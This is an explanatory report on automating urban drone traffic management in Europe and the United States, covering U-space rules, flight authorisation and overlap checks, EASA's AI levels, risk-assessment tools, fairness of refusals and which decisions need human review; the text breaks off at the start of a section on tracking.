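# Delegating routine air traffic tasks in urban airspace to AI, and the decisions that should stay with people

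## How urban air traffic is managed, and who does what

Urban air traffic management keeps aircraft apart, and clear of people and buildings, in the low airspace over and around a city. Helicopters have used that airspace for decades, and airliners cross it near airports. Drones now use it too, to deliver parcels or inspect roofs, and manufacturers hope to add air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off vertically with a few passengers on board. In conventional aviation, a controller, who is licensed to keep aircraft apart, approves flights, follows them and responds when one goes wrong. For drones, regulators in Europe and the United States have chosen to have companies provide most of this service through software, with controllers involved only where drones might meet crewed aircraft.

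### Why conventional control does not stretch to drones

Conventional air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, each managed by one to three controllers. Only they know where every aircraft in the sector is and which restrictions apply, so a pilot who wants to turn, climb or change speed has to ask them first, normally by radio. Kopardekar calls this management by permission in *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations*. He is the NASA researcher behind unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), the general name outside Europe for digital drone traffic services. He has an interest in promoting UTM, but his figures for conventional control are standard.

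In American en route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, each sector has a threshold of 18 aircraft, give or take three. When forecasts exceed it, supervisors can hold traffic back or add staff. The count is a rough measure of workload, but it gives the order of magnitude. Eighteen aircraft in a line on one route are easier to handle than fewer that converge or climb through each other's altitudes. A thousand drones in the air at once would fill 56 such sectors. Dividing the airspace into smaller sectors helps less than one might expect, because every new boundary adds hand-offs between controllers, which Kopardekar lists among the factors that add to their workload.

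Spacing is a further obstacle. En route controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Small drones are meant to fly at or below 400 feet, which leaves room for only one layer, so a circular city 20 km across would hold about seven aircraft at that spacing. Drones over a city would fly closer together, which would leave controllers less time to notice a conflict and tell a pilot how to avoid it.

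According to Kopardekar, conventional air traffic in the United States has peaked at about 7,000 aircraft at a time, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects about 1.12 million small commercial drones by 2028. If one in a hundred of those drones flew at the same time, there would be about 11,200 in the air, more than the peak for conventional aircraft.

The strain already shows at today's far lower traffic volumes around airports, where drone pilots have needed a controller's clearance for each flight. In Germany, members of a drone pilots' association complained that these clearances had become rare or unobtainable. The air navigation provider is now starting to publish general clearances for parts of the airport control zones, according to BVCP's *Neue Regelungen für Drohnenflüge in Kontrollzonen*, so a pilot who meets the published conditions no longer has to ask. Flights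 close to the runway still need an individual clearance. On 26 November 2026, the Dutch government went further by letting commercial drone operators fly across much of the port of Rotterdam without a clearance or continuous radio contact. They instead register their flight area with the port's Airspace Centre through a web application, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance across much of Rotterdam* (2026).

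### What U-space and UTM put in its place

In UTM, all operators see each other's plans, instead of sending requests to one controller who has all the information. Companies rather than controllers provide flight planning, coordination between flights and conformance monitoring (checking whether a drone stays inside the airspace it reserved). The aviation authority tells operators where they may not fly and leaves the rest to them. Kopardekar calls this management by exception. It differs from supervision by exception, in which a system acts alone and calls a person only for the cases it flags. Under Kopardekar's scheme, an operator may well have a human pilot watching the entire flight.

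NASA tested the exchange of flight plans in four stages of rising difficulty, from remote countryside to flights over Reno, Nevada, and Corpus Christi, Texas. In questionnaires and debriefings, operators reported that seeing this shared information helped them keep their drones apart. This is evidence that the exchange works over a populated area, but not that it would work with thousands of drones, since a photograph from the Reno trial shows only four. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since published a common UTM framework. US law has developed more slowly. PwCコンサルティング's *ReAMoプロジェクト 海外制度/国際標準化動向調査 月次レポート* (2026), a Japanese survey of foreign drone rules, still listed the FAA's rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight as drafts in mid-2026.

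Europe has the law but hardly any of the airspace. U-space is the European set of digital services, and also the airspace that a member state designates for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) makes four services compulsory there:

- network identification, which transmits who is flying and where;
- geo-awareness, which passes on airspace limits and temporary closures;
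- flight authorisation, the approval of one planned flight;
- traffic information, which shows the operator other aircraft nearby.

A state may add weather information and conformance monitoring. Certified service providers supply all these services to drone operators, and a large operator may obtain a certificate and serve itself. The services draw on a common information service, which gives everyone the same data on boundaries, restrictions and active providers. A state can entrust this common service to a single body, as Spain has done with its air navigation company ENAIRE, according to SkyGrid (2026).

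The design's most disputed feature is that several competing providers may serve the same airspace. Each must know immediately which flights the others have authorised, or they may clear two drones to use the same space at the same time. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* describes this as a hard distributed computing problem that regulators should have avoided by centralising flight approval. FLARM sells collision-avoidance equipment and would profit from a system that relies on it, though the slow spread of U-space gives its complaint some support.

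The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the Union's aviation rules, has proposed a lighter version of U-space in which states could drop flight authorisation where there is little traffic. This version would be available only outside urban areas, controlled airspace and complex environments such as ports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*. All four services would therefore remain compulsory over cities.

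### One delivery flight, from request to landing

Suppose a warehouse sends a spare part by drone to a garage across the city, through U-space airspace inside an airport's controlled airspace. The European Commission's regulation sets out the duties involved in such a flight.

Two decisions come before this parcel's flight, and neither is specific to the parcel. The member state has designated the airspace after a risk assessment, and that designation sets what equipment drones need there and what conditions they fly under. The aviation authority has also given the operator, the company that flies the drone, permission to operate if its type of flight needs it.

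On the day of the flight, the operator checks the geo-awareness service for restrictions, such as a temporary closure around a stadium. It plans a route that avoids them and asks its service provider for a flight authorisation. The provider checks the block of space and time the flight would reserve, called the operation volume, against airspace limits and other flights, then accepts or refuses the request. If it accepts, it also sets a tolerance for how far the drone may stray from its plan. When the drone is ready, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation, and the drone may take off only after the provider confirms.

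During flight, the network identification service transmits the drone's position, height, course and speed, together with the operator's registration number and the remote pilot's location. Air traffic units, other service providers and the authorities can receive these data, and the public can see part of them. If a second drone approaches from the left, the traffic information service shows it to the operator, who must act to avoid a collision. This is the greatest difference from conventional control, where a controller would issue an instruction rather than only provide information.

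A gust then pushes the drone beyond its tolerance. If the state requires conformance monitoring in this airspace, the service alerts the operator, and the provider warns other operators nearby, other providers and the air traffic units concerned. Even where monitoring is not required, the operator must stay within the authorisation or request a new one.

Two minutes later a rescue helicopter needs to cross. The controller, who is responsible for the helicopter but not the drone, closes part of the U-space airspace to keep crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart. This is called dynamic airspace reconfiguration. The provider must update or withdraw every authorisation the closure affects. The operator then carries out the change, using the contingency procedure it has already made available to the provider if necessary. The controller does not need to speak to the drone's pilot. Once the helicopter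 has passed, the drone flies on under its amended authorisation and lands at the garage, and its identification data stop when the flight ends.

No one at the service provider has to look at any of this. EASA's workshop slides, *From the concept to the implementation* (2023), describe U-space as automated processing and decisions "with limited human involvement". Ramírez (2026) points out in *U-space Light* that what the provider owes the operator if its software makes an error depends largely on their contract.

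### Which roles exist and which are proposals

Operators, controllers and aviation authorities exist everywhere. The law also provides for service providers, but only a small number exist. The authority certifies and oversees these providers, monitors safety events and assesses performance, but does not handle individual flights.

National governments decide on the airspace, and municipalities take part through what the regulation calls a coordination mechanism, a process of hearings and consultation. According to EASA, this process ends in recommendations, not decisions. In Bulgaria, the first such hearing took place in the town of Rakovski. In Belgium, the transport ministry makes the final decision after advice from the aviation authority. Rotterdam is an exception to this advisory role. Its port authority, about 71% owned by the municipality, already does daily operational work by running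 the centre where drone operators register their flights.

Researchers have proposed a traffic coordinator who would oversee all drone and air taxi traffic over a city, much as a controller oversees a sector. Some projects call this person a UAM (urban air mobility) coordinator. No such job exists in the European rules. EASA told its 2023 workshop that neither air traffic control nor a "UTM controller" is responsible for flights in U-space. The regulation does include a "U-space coordinator", but that official organises consultations and does not manage traffic.

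In the same slides, EASA also listed passenger flights, which would include air taxis, as something U-space does not yet support. An air taxi with a pilot on board would have to fly much as a helicopter does now, under a controller's direction when near an airport.

### Three kinds of software

Almost everything in the spare-part flight can run without machine learning, but press releases and some researchers use "AI" for any software that makes decisions. Three kinds of software therefore need to be distinguished.

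Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as refusing a flight if its volume overlaps an authorised one, or sending an alert if a drone is more than a set distance off its route. A program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer to the same input every time, and an investigator can trace any refusal to a line of code. The core of flight authorisation uses fixed rules to check for overlaps, apply priorities, and handle flights of equal priority on a first come, first served basis.

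Optimisation software searches many possible plans for the best one. A person sets an objective (the least total delay, for instance) and constraints (no two operation volumes may overlap), and the program looks for departure times and routes that satisfy the constraints and score well on the objective. 24tv.ua's *Тривимірні магістралі замість заторів* reported on one such study, of drone routes for Dubai, and described the software as artificial intelligence. The study's best method for large cases was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate plans, combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. It gave logistics operators 9% more profit than the rival methods and cut computing time by two thirds. It did not learn from past flights. It may be hard to tell why the program chose a particular plan, but anyone can check the plan against the constraints, and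 so can software that follows fixed rules.

A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by people, so its behaviour depends on its training data. A network trained on thousands of radar tracks may recognise that a drone is about to leave its route before any threshold is crossed. It may also fail on a type of drone missing from the data, and its code will not show why. Large language models, which produce text and can summarise messages or answer a coordinator's questions, are also machine-learning systems. Evidence that machine-learning systems are safe has to come mostly from tests within their operating conditions, the range of situations for which their makers designed and tested them.

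EASA defines AI slightly differently. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines it as technology that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and the agency's scheme includes search and optimisation as well as machine learning. The scheme treats language models as a possible hybrid of learning and logic. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest guidance, explains that hand-written rules are excluded. EASA would therefore count the Dubai route planner as AI, but not the overlap check that refuses a flight.

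### EASA's categories of human-AI working

EASA currently sorts systems that count as AI into four levels, according to how much the person hands over to them. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, described Level 0 as information automation with no link to decisions, Level 1 as "augmentation and assistance", Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" and Level 3 as "advanced automation". Levels 1 to 3 each divide in two, giving six categories, 1A to 3B.

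The version that covers Level 3 is a draft, which EASA (2026) published as Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and opened for comments until 12 August 2026. The descriptions below paraphrase the account in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The urban examples are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

| Category | Division of work | Example in urban traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | AI sharpens what the person perceives; the person decides | A learned classifier separates drones from birds on the traffic coordinator's screen |
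| 1B, human assistance | AI helps the person choose; the person still decides | Software ranks three detours around a closed block, and the coordinator picks one |
| 2A, cooperation | AI decides and acts towards the person's goal; the person can override it | The coordinator asks for a clear corridor, and the system delays departures to make one |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and AI share a goal and a picture of the situation, and communicate about both | In a thunderstorm the assistant reroutes parcel drones while the coordinator handles air taxis, and they swap tasks as the storm moves |
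| 3A, advanced automation with a remote person | AI has full authority; a person steps in when alerted | The system separates drones by itself and calls someone when a drone stops responding |
| 3B, advanced automation without a person | AI has full authority and no person takes part | The same system runs all night with nobody on duty |

From Level 2A, the machine rather than the person makes the decision, although the person can still take it back. At Level 3, authority also passes to the machine. Supervision by exception corresponds to Level 3A. Whether the person called in can do anything useful at that moment depends on human attention, which the category does not cover. For Level 3, the draft also considers delegated oversight, in which an independent automatic system monitors in place of a human.

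EASA's ladder classifies only AI, not automation in general. When a rule-based program refuses a flight with nobody present, it looks like 3B to the operator who receives the refusal, but EASA leaves it off the ladder because it is ordinary software. A low category therefore does not prove that a person is doing the work. The rules for the higher levels are not close to complete either. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 on AI trustworthiness covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

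### Two meanings of "strategic"

Aviation uses "strategic" for things done well before the event and "tactical" for things done during it. Strategic deconfliction means removing overlaps between planned flights before take-off. This can be routine work, which software may do thousands of times a day for parcel deliveries.

In ordinary speech, and in most arguments about what to leave to people, a strategic decision sets goals, priorities, limits or acceptable risk for many flights at once. European legislators made such a decision in 2021 when they gave police and rescue flights priority. Applying that rule to an individual parcel flight is routine. In the Dubai study, searching for good routes was a routine job for an algorithm, but choosing to score those routes by operators' profit rather than by noise over homes was a strategic decision in this sense.

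The two meanings of "strategic" sometimes coincide. EASA's 2023 slides place the designation of U-space airspace in the "strategic" layer of protection, and that decision is both made long in advance and determines what risk a city will accept. But in the aviation sense, a rule such as "people keep the strategic decisions" would require a human to approve every parcel flight, which is the arrangement U-space and UTM were meant to replace.

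### How much is flying in late 2026

There is very little of the traffic that U-space was designed for. In June 2026 the European Union had one "very limited" U-space area and three certified service providers (Butterworth-Hayes, *EASA, European Commission propose new “U-space light” to accelerate U-space deployment*). FLARM still counted a single area in September. EASA certified the first provider in May 2025 (CAPA, *EASA certifies ANRA Technologies as the first U-space service provider*, 2025), and Italy announced Europe's fourth provider on 25 November 2026 (LSDI, *Droni, ENAC certifica STRADAai per i servizi U-Space*, 2026).

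Drones fly over European cities mostly outside U-space, under permissions that authorities grant to individual operators. An EASA survey of eleven states, cited by Unmanned Airspace, found 2,486 active permissions. Of these, 496 allowed flight beyond the pilot's sight, and 89 supported operations that covered their costs. Those 89 were concentrated in Germany and Norway. The American fleet is far larger, but Kopardekar puts delivery at 0.07% of the commercial drone market in 2024. His closest example of shared urban traffic is a set of early flights near Dallas by several companies.

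Air taxis are further behind. The autumn 2026 headlines in Unmanned Airspace's *Urban air mobility* are mostly about plans and demonstrations, such as a test centre in Abu Dhabi, a restructured programme in South Korea, a remotely piloted cargo flight in New Mexico, and passenger flights in Sri Lanka due to start within two or three months. Sur in English's *Malaga to serve as testing ground* reports that in Málaga, one of the European test sites, simulations are due in 2027 and flights between the airport and Marbella around November 2028. Research on dense urban air traffic therefore has to rely largely on simulation.

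## Approving flights

In U-space, an operator needs a flight authorisation for each flight, even if the same drone flew the same route an hour earlier. Software that follows fixed rules can answer most authorisation requests. AI could help with some of the rest, but a few kinds of request still need a person's judgement.

### From request to answer

The European Commission's regulation requires a flight request to give the drone's serial number, the operator's registration number, the type of flight, the planned path in space and time, and how long the drone can stay in the air. The request must also state how the drone identifies itself and communicates, and what it will do if it loses contact with its pilot. A computer can read most of these fields without interpreting any text.

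Under Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation, the provider checks that the request is complete and compares the path with permanent and temporary airspace limits. According to EASA's guidance, the constraints on authorisations and the allowed deviation from the plan depend on the design of each U-space airspace, so they may differ between cities. The provider considers weather only where the state requires a weather information service, and elsewhere the operator alone has to assess it.

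If the planned flight overlaps an authorised one, the provider gives priority to "special operations", which include police, rescue, medical and firefighting flights. Otherwise, it applies first come, first served.

Each accepted request receives a unique number. When a provider refuses a request, it may propose another time or route but does not have to. After accepting a flight, the provider keeps checking the authorisation against new restrictions and information about crewed aircraft, and amends or withdraws it where necessary.

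The operator's permission to operate covers the pilot's skill and the drone's maintenance, which none of these steps checks. The rules were contentious. In EASA's consultation on its U-space guidance, flight authorisation drew more comments than any other topic except airspace risk assessment, according to EASA's summary of the responses.

### The overlap test

The search for overlaps is a small piece of geometry. Let an operation volume consist of a region of space R and a period of time that starts at s and ends at e. Volumes 1 and 2 conflict if and only if

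R₁ ∩ R₂ ≠ ∅, and s₁ < e₂, and s₂ < e₁.

The first condition means that the two regions share at least one point, and the other two mean that the periods overlap. Drones may therefore use the same place at different times, or at the same time if they fly at different heights. A volume that ends at 10:07 does not conflict with one that starts at 10:07.

Most flights reserve a chain of volumes, and two flights conflict if any volume of one conflicts with any volume of the other. Shorter volumes waste less space, but the drone has to keep to its timetable more closely. For example, if a ten-minute flight reserves ten equal volumes for two minutes each, instead of its whole route for ten minutes, it blocks only a fifth as much airspace, measured as volume multiplied by time.

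The test rejects some flights that would never have come near each other, because a drone fills only a tiny part of its volume. It also protects two drones only while both stay inside their volumes. But its result is exact, so a machine-learning system would not improve on it.

In October 2025, Unifly, a drone traffic software company, demonstrated pre-flight deconfliction and in-flight separation during an open day at an airfield in Romania (DroneXL, 2025). A supplier's demonstration is weak evidence of how well the software would handle the volume of flight requests in a city.

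### Two deliveries and a medical flight

The numbers in this example are invented. Two delivery drones, flight A with groceries and flight B with a spare part, need to cross the same block of air above a river. The provider leaves at least 30 seconds between reservations. Later, a third drone, flight M, needs to carry blood to a hospital.

| Flight | Request sent | Height | First plan | After the first conflict | After the medical request |
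|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, groceries | 09:30 | 60–90 m | 10:04:00–10:07:00 | unchanged | 10:08:30–10:11:30 |
| B, spare part | 09:41 | 70–100 m | 10:06:00–10:09:00 | 10:07:30–10:10:30 | 10:12:00–10:15:00 |
| M, blood | 09:58 | 60–100 m | 10:05:00–10:08:00 | not yet requested | 10:05:00–10:08:00 |

A and B overlap between 70 and 90 metres, from 10:06 to 10:07. A's request came first, so the provider refuses B's and proposes a start 90 seconds later. B's operator accepts. Before confirming, the provider runs the test again on the rest of B's route, because the delay could have created a conflict somewhere else.

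At 09:58 the provider receives a request for the blood delivery to use the block from 10:05 to 10:08, which overlaps both reservations. The delivery has priority, so the provider accepts the request and delays the other two flights, which are still on the ground. A now crosses four and a half minutes later than planned, and B six minutes later.

The provider could also have let B cross before A. B would then have been two and a half minutes late and A eight, for the same total delay of ten and a half minutes. Under first come, first served, A goes first. But if B were carrying a hot meal, its operator might have paid A's operator to swap, and neither the rule nor the total delay accounts for that.

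### Approvals in the United States

Near American airports, pilots of small drones request access through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), an FAA system that they reach through private companies' apps. The FAA has divided the airspace around airports into squares and given each a maximum height. LAANC approves requests at or below that height almost at once. Requests to fly higher, up to 400 feet, go to air traffic staff. *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) describes LAANC as a rule-based system that concentrates on airspace restrictions and ignores the weather, the drone and the pilot's ability. An approval also does not reserve any airspace, so two pilots may be approved for the same park at the same time and must then keep their drones apart by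 eye.

Companies that deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight, as they do near Dallas, coordinate their shared flights among themselves. Under the industry standard ASTM F3548, each company's software registers its planned volumes in a shared directory. The directory lists the other companies with flights in the area, and the software gets the details from them and runs the overlap test. If someone has added or changed a flight in the meantime, the directory rejects the new entry and the software has to check again. This guards against double bookings, which competing providers in Europe also have to avoid.

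The geometric check for overlapping flights is the same in Europe and the United States, but in Europe a certified provider refuses a conflicting request and is accountable for the refusal. Near Dallas, the company itself finds that the space is taken and picks another time.

### Where AI could help

Language models are an obvious choice for turning requests in ordinary language into coordinates, heights and times. For example, a film crew might ask to film Saturday's regatta from the north bank, staying below the bridge. A model could mistakenly put the drone on the south bank, and fixed rules that catch a missing end time or an impossible height would not catch this error. The provider should therefore show the crew the planned flight on a map and have them confirm it before running any checks. The model should not set the flight's priority, since anyone can write "urgent medical delivery"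 in an email. The provider can instead take the priority from a register of hospitals and emergency services.

Demand forecasts carry less risk. A machine-learning program might predict that requests for a corridor near a stadium will triple on Friday evening, which would let operators move flexible flights beforehand. The provider can compare each forecast with the requests that actually arrive. A bad forecast wastes capacity, but it cannot put two drones in the same place, because every flight still has to pass the overlap test.

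When software proposes alternative plans, the provider protects against unsafe suggestions by running all the same checks on each one. With hundreds of flights, a delay that removes one conflict often creates another, and search programs are good at finding combinations that work. The operator should judge whether the new plan still serves its purpose. The European project FlightAI set out to add an AI search to an existing risk assessment tool so that it could suggest safer routes. The earlier tool required experts to enter much of the information by hand and offered no alternative when a plan failed, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

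Errors in allocating scarce slots are harder to catch. The block above the river has room for 17 flights an hour, since each needs three minutes and a 30-second gap. If 25 operators want to cross in the same hour, eight have to go elsewhere. An optimisation program could choose the eight to keep total delay low. Its plan would pass every safety check even if the same small company lost out every evening. To detect this, the provider would have to compare delays and refusals by operator over several weeks, and rerun the same requests under first come, first served to see which operators gained from the program.

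Machine learning could also estimate how dangerous a flight would be, but little data exists to train it. Gohar and colleagues noted in 2024 that LAANC collects no detailed data about requests and that companies had tried UTM only in controlled pilot tests. They expect automated approval to begin with rules and turn to machine learning as data accumulate. Because accidents are rare, a model that underestimates risk could run for months before a crash exposed the error. A provider should first run the model without letting it decide anything, and compare its ratings with those of safety analysts.

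### The SafeTeam risk assistant

SafeTeam, a European research project, built a risk assistant that uses air traffic records instead of past approvals. It supports the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which operators prepare when applying to an aviation authority for permission to operate. This assessment comes before flight authorisation, but a provider could apply the same risk calculation to a single flight.

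SafeTeam's *Drone Risk Assessment Digital Assistant* (2025) explains the method. The assistant divides the area around a planned route into cells, each with a radius of 612 metres in the basic version, and counts the aircraft that crossed them. It estimates the risk of a mid-air collision in a cell as

aircraft per hour × share flying low enough × probability that a drone is in the cell × 0.1 × 0.01.

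The 0.1 is the assumed probability that two aircraft already too close together nearly collide, and the 0.01 is the assumed probability that such a near miss becomes a collision. The assistant adds up the risk from every cell on the route and compares the total with a limit of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or one collision every ten million hours. With typical values, a route passes if fewer than about one aircraft an hour crosses its cells.

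The assistant colours cells red, orange or green according to traffic. It colours cells with almost no recorded traffic blue, for unknown risk, rather than green, because ground receivers probably do not cover them.

The team tested the assistant on 16 days of traffic around Marseille and Aix-en-Provence in June 2022. The calculated risk of a planned high-speed railway inspection was twice the permitted limit. Of 36 test routes running north to south, 17 met the limit. The team discarded five of these because more than a quarter of their cells were blue, leaving 12. The 25% threshold is a judgement. A route with a fifth of its cells blue still passes, and those cells add almost nothing to its calculated risk.

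When a route failed, the assistant looked for alternatives. Small detours reduced the risk of the railway flight by a quarter, which was not enough. Halving the number of daily flights would have brought the risk within the limit. Flying at night also looked safer, but so many cells turned blue that the team considered the result very uncertain. The best alternative depends on the job. A drone that leaves the railway cannot inspect it, whereas a parcel drone can take a detour more easily than it can wait.

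These results depend heavily on assumptions. No recorded aircraft flew over the railway route below 120 metres, the drone's maximum height. The team therefore counted aircraft up to 1,000 metres and multiplied by the share it expected to fly below that height. That share, based on Danish figures, was 0.1% for aeroplanes and 5% for helicopters. Over a city with frequent rescue flights, an error in the helicopter figure could change whether a route passes. The closest the project came to urban traffic was a map of 1,859 emergency helicopter flights around Toulouse.

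City operators would also gain less from the assistant. Over the countryside, an operator who proves that the air risk is lower may be able to use a cheaper drone that meets less demanding safety requirements. Over urban areas, the required safety level in the SORA table for small drones with a parachute is the same for the three lowest of the four air risk classes, because the danger to people below already determines it.

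Spain's aviation authority reviewed the assistant in SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025). It warned that the assistant misses aircraft that do not transmit their position, and that a method built on French data may need new tests elsewhere. It was also concerned that users would mistake a lack of data for a lack of risk. The authority called for minimum standards for data coverage and noted that the operator remains accountable for a plan made with the assistant's help. The next step was to run user trials measuring trust and mental workload.

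The project refers to machine learning, but its published calculation consists of counting, multiplication and a simple search. This makes the results easier to explain, because an operator can see which cells cause a route to fail. Newer work may be harder to explain. According to CORDIS, a project called U-AGREE is adding privacy, security and environmental impact to the risk assessment, and these are much harder to measure than the number of aircraft.

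### What drone users think

Gohar and colleagues surveyed drone users, emergency responders and members of the public in the United States about automated flight approval. They described imaginary flights by four features: the pilot, the drone, the conditions and the mission. Each feature had three levels, and the researchers picked nine of the 81 possible combinations. Each respondent saw five of the nine at random, decided whether to approve each flight and rated how much each feature mattered. Of 96 responses, 46 were usable. Most respondents flew drones themselves.

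Overall, users gave the most weight to the weather and the nature of the mission, and less to the history of the pilot or drone. LAANC does not factor in the weather, and European providers have to consider it only in some airspace, so existing approvals can leave out a factor users consider essential.

Respondents often disagreed about whether to approve a flight. In one case, a pilot wanted to inspect a building. Conditions were good, but the pilot was inexperienced and had once crashed a different drone into a house. Eleven people approved the flight, 13 refused it and two were unsure.

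In written comments, some people rejected the technology outright. "Don't use AI for this," one wrote. Others would accept automated decisions if a person supervised them. Many wanted a person involved because the combination of factors could make a decision very complex. One commenter asked how AI could judge the urgency of an emergency.

The comments do not show how common these views are. Few people wrote any, Gohar and colleagues do not count how many held each opinion, and some of the comments came from social media posts about the survey. The split votes matter more for the design of an approval system, because if drone pilots disagree about a borderline case, a machine-learning program has no agreed answer to learn.

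The supervision that respondents had in mind could take two forms. A person could watch the software's decisions and step in when one looks wrong, which the researchers call "human on the loop". Or the software could send difficult requests to a person before anyone decides. For their future work, the researchers favour automated first decisions, with people handling appeals and complex cases. They also suggest adding conditional approval as a third answer besides yes and no.

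### How approvals go wrong

Wrong data can make the overlap test give a wrong result even when the software works perfectly. Suppose an operator in Marseille enters a summer take-off time of 10:00 local time, and the provider's software reads it as Coordinated Universal Time and reserves space for noon local time. The operator should discover the mistake when asking to activate the flight two hours before the reserved time. An error in the route could go unnoticed until the drone leaves its reserved volume.

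False or missing statements are harder to detect. Gohar and colleagues describe a drone that nearly crashed after radio interference and needed repairs. A few days later, another pilot flew it unrepaired, and it crashed. An approval system that relies on the operator's statements would have allowed the second flight. A fixed rule against approving any drone on a shared list of grounded drones could have stopped it, if someone had reported the first incident.

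Operators can also exploit a first come, first served rule. In the block above the river, a large operator could reserve 12 of the 17 hourly slots at midnight and use only five, leaving seven empty while other operators are turned away. An operator could also reserve more airspace than its drones need, or describe an ordinary delivery as medical.

One remedy is to resolve conflicts at a fixed time before take-off, so that everyone who has filed by then has an equal claim. QWIRTTA, a European research project, calls this timing a fundamental question for drone traffic management. An early deadline encourages speculative bookings, while a late one leaves operators little time to change their plans. Providers could also charge for unused reservations, though this would be hardest on small operators.

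Refusals can be unfair even when everyone follows the rules. A company that plans its flights weeks ahead will always reserve airspace before a roofer who hears about a leak that morning. The American survey found concern that growing commercial traffic would restrict hobbyists' access to the airspace. The UK aviation authority's principles for AI, which SafeTeam applies to its assistants, call for fair commercial outcomes and a way to contest harmful ones. An appeal takes too long for someone who wants to fly in ten minutes, so that operator needs an immediate reason for the refusal and an alternative. The authority can examine patterns of refusals later.

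A machine-learning program could add unfairness by copying the judgments of the people who supplied its examples. In the building inspection case, five of 16 certified pilots approved the flight, compared with six of 10 other respondents. The samples are too small to show that the groups differ, but a program trained on the pilots' answers would probably refuse the flight, while one trained on the other respondents' answers would probably approve it.

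Having a person approve every request would not solve these problems. At 600 requests an hour, one approver would have six seconds for each. Since almost all requests are sound, an approver who accepts everything will be right almost every time, and no one may notice that the checking has stopped. A provider can test for this by inserting fake requests with known errors and counting how many the approver catches. If most get through, the approver is delaying flights and taking the blame for errors while adding little safety.

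Andres Van Swalm, Unifly's chief executive, argues in CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace* that drone traffic management should avoid manual processes wherever possible because they will not scale safely. Unifly sells software that would replace manual processes, but for routine requests, the arithmetic supports his argument.

### Which requests need a person

Software can approve a flight request on its own if fixed rules can verify everything the decision depends on. The operator's permission must be valid, the data must be complete and consistent, and the flight must stay within published limits and clear of other reservations. Most parcel deliveries on established routes would qualify. A flight that needs a short delay would also qualify if its operator accepts the new time, as would a medical flight whose priority the software can confirm from a register. All three flights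 in the worked example could go ahead without human review.

Other requests need a person because the rules do not settle the question, or because the facts are in doubt:

| Request | Why a person should review it |
|---|---|
| An exception to an airspace limit, such as inspecting a bridge in a closed zone | The rule gives a clear refusal; the authority has to decide whether to make an exception |
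| A priority claim from an operator not on the register | The software cannot tell whether the emergency is real |
| Two medical flights that cannot both arrive in time | They have equal priority, and first come, first served ignores which patient is in greater danger |
| A route with many cells of unknown risk | More data or local knowledge may be needed before anyone can call it safe |
| A new type of drone or operation | It may fall outside the operating conditions of any AI system used to assess it |
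| An appeal against repeated refusals | The operator is disputing the rule or model that produced them |

The reviewer must have few enough of these cases to study each one, and must be free to disagree with the software. LAANC already works roughly this way when it passes requests above the published height to air traffic staff.

If no reviewer is available in time, the software should normally refuse the flight, since a drone that has not taken off endangers no one. But if the operator claims a medical emergency and the flight is otherwise safe, the provider should grant priority at once and verify the claim afterwards. A false claim would delay other operators by a few minutes, while a patient could die if a real emergency flight were refused.

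## Monitoring traffic and keeping aircraft apart

Flight authorisation separates drones only while each one stays inside its operation volume, and only from aircraft that have also reserved a volume. After take-off, people or software must track aircraft, notice when one strays, and change its path or speed before it comes too close to another. Software can do most of this with fixed rules and old statistical methods. The weak point is the data, because nearly every stage depends on aircraft reporting their own positions.

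### From position report to manoeuvre

| Stage | Receives | Computes | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position reporting | Satellite signals and height readings on board | The aircraft's position, height, course and speed | A report, often once a second |
| Tracking | Reports, plus radar or camera detections if there are any | The most likely position and velocity of each aircraft | One track per aircraft, with its likely error |
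| Conformance monitoring | Tracks and authorised operation volumes | Whether each drone is in the right place at the right time | An alert if it is not |
| Prediction | Tracks, and flight plans if available | Where each aircraft will be in the next seconds or minutes | Predicted paths |
| Conflict detection | Predicted paths | How close each pair will come | A list of conflicts and the time left |
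| Alerting | Conflicts and conformance alerts | Who needs to know, and how urgently | Warnings to operators, other providers or controllers |
| Tactical conflict resolution | A conflict, and what each aircraft is able to do | A change of speed, height or course | A command to the drone or advice to its operator |

In U-space, the service provider warns drone operators about nearby traffic, and the operators are responsible for avoiding it. EASA's *Electronic Conspicuity in U-space without ATC* describes how this works for crewed aircraft that cross U-space without air traffic control. The pilot carries a device that transmits the aircraft's position, the service provider shows that position to nearby drone operators, and the operators steer clear. The pilot gets no information about the drones, and nobody on the drone side can reach the pilot by radio. EASA has not yet prescribed how far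 away a drone must stay. It expects the operator to manoeuvre within the authorised volume where possible, for instance by slowing down. Software that resolves conflicts between drones by itself therefore goes beyond what U-space now offers, and most of the evidence about it comes from simulation.

### Position reports and tracks

Every reported position contains some error. EASA's *AMC and GM to SERA* (2022), guidance on the European rules of the air, requires a statement of accuracy at 95% confidence for crewed aircraft that make themselves visible to drones. If the stated accuracy is 10 metres, about one report in twenty may be further off than that. The guidance leaves optional the containment radius, a wider limit that the error should almost never exceed. Without it, tracking software has no bound on the rare large errors that matter most for collisions.

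Height also causes problems because satellite receivers measure it from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while aviation charts usually give it above sea level. In much of western Europe, the two heights differ by more than 40 metres, enough to put a drone in the wrong layer if software fails to convert between them.

Tracking software commonly uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where the aircraft should be by now and then corrects the prediction with the latest report:

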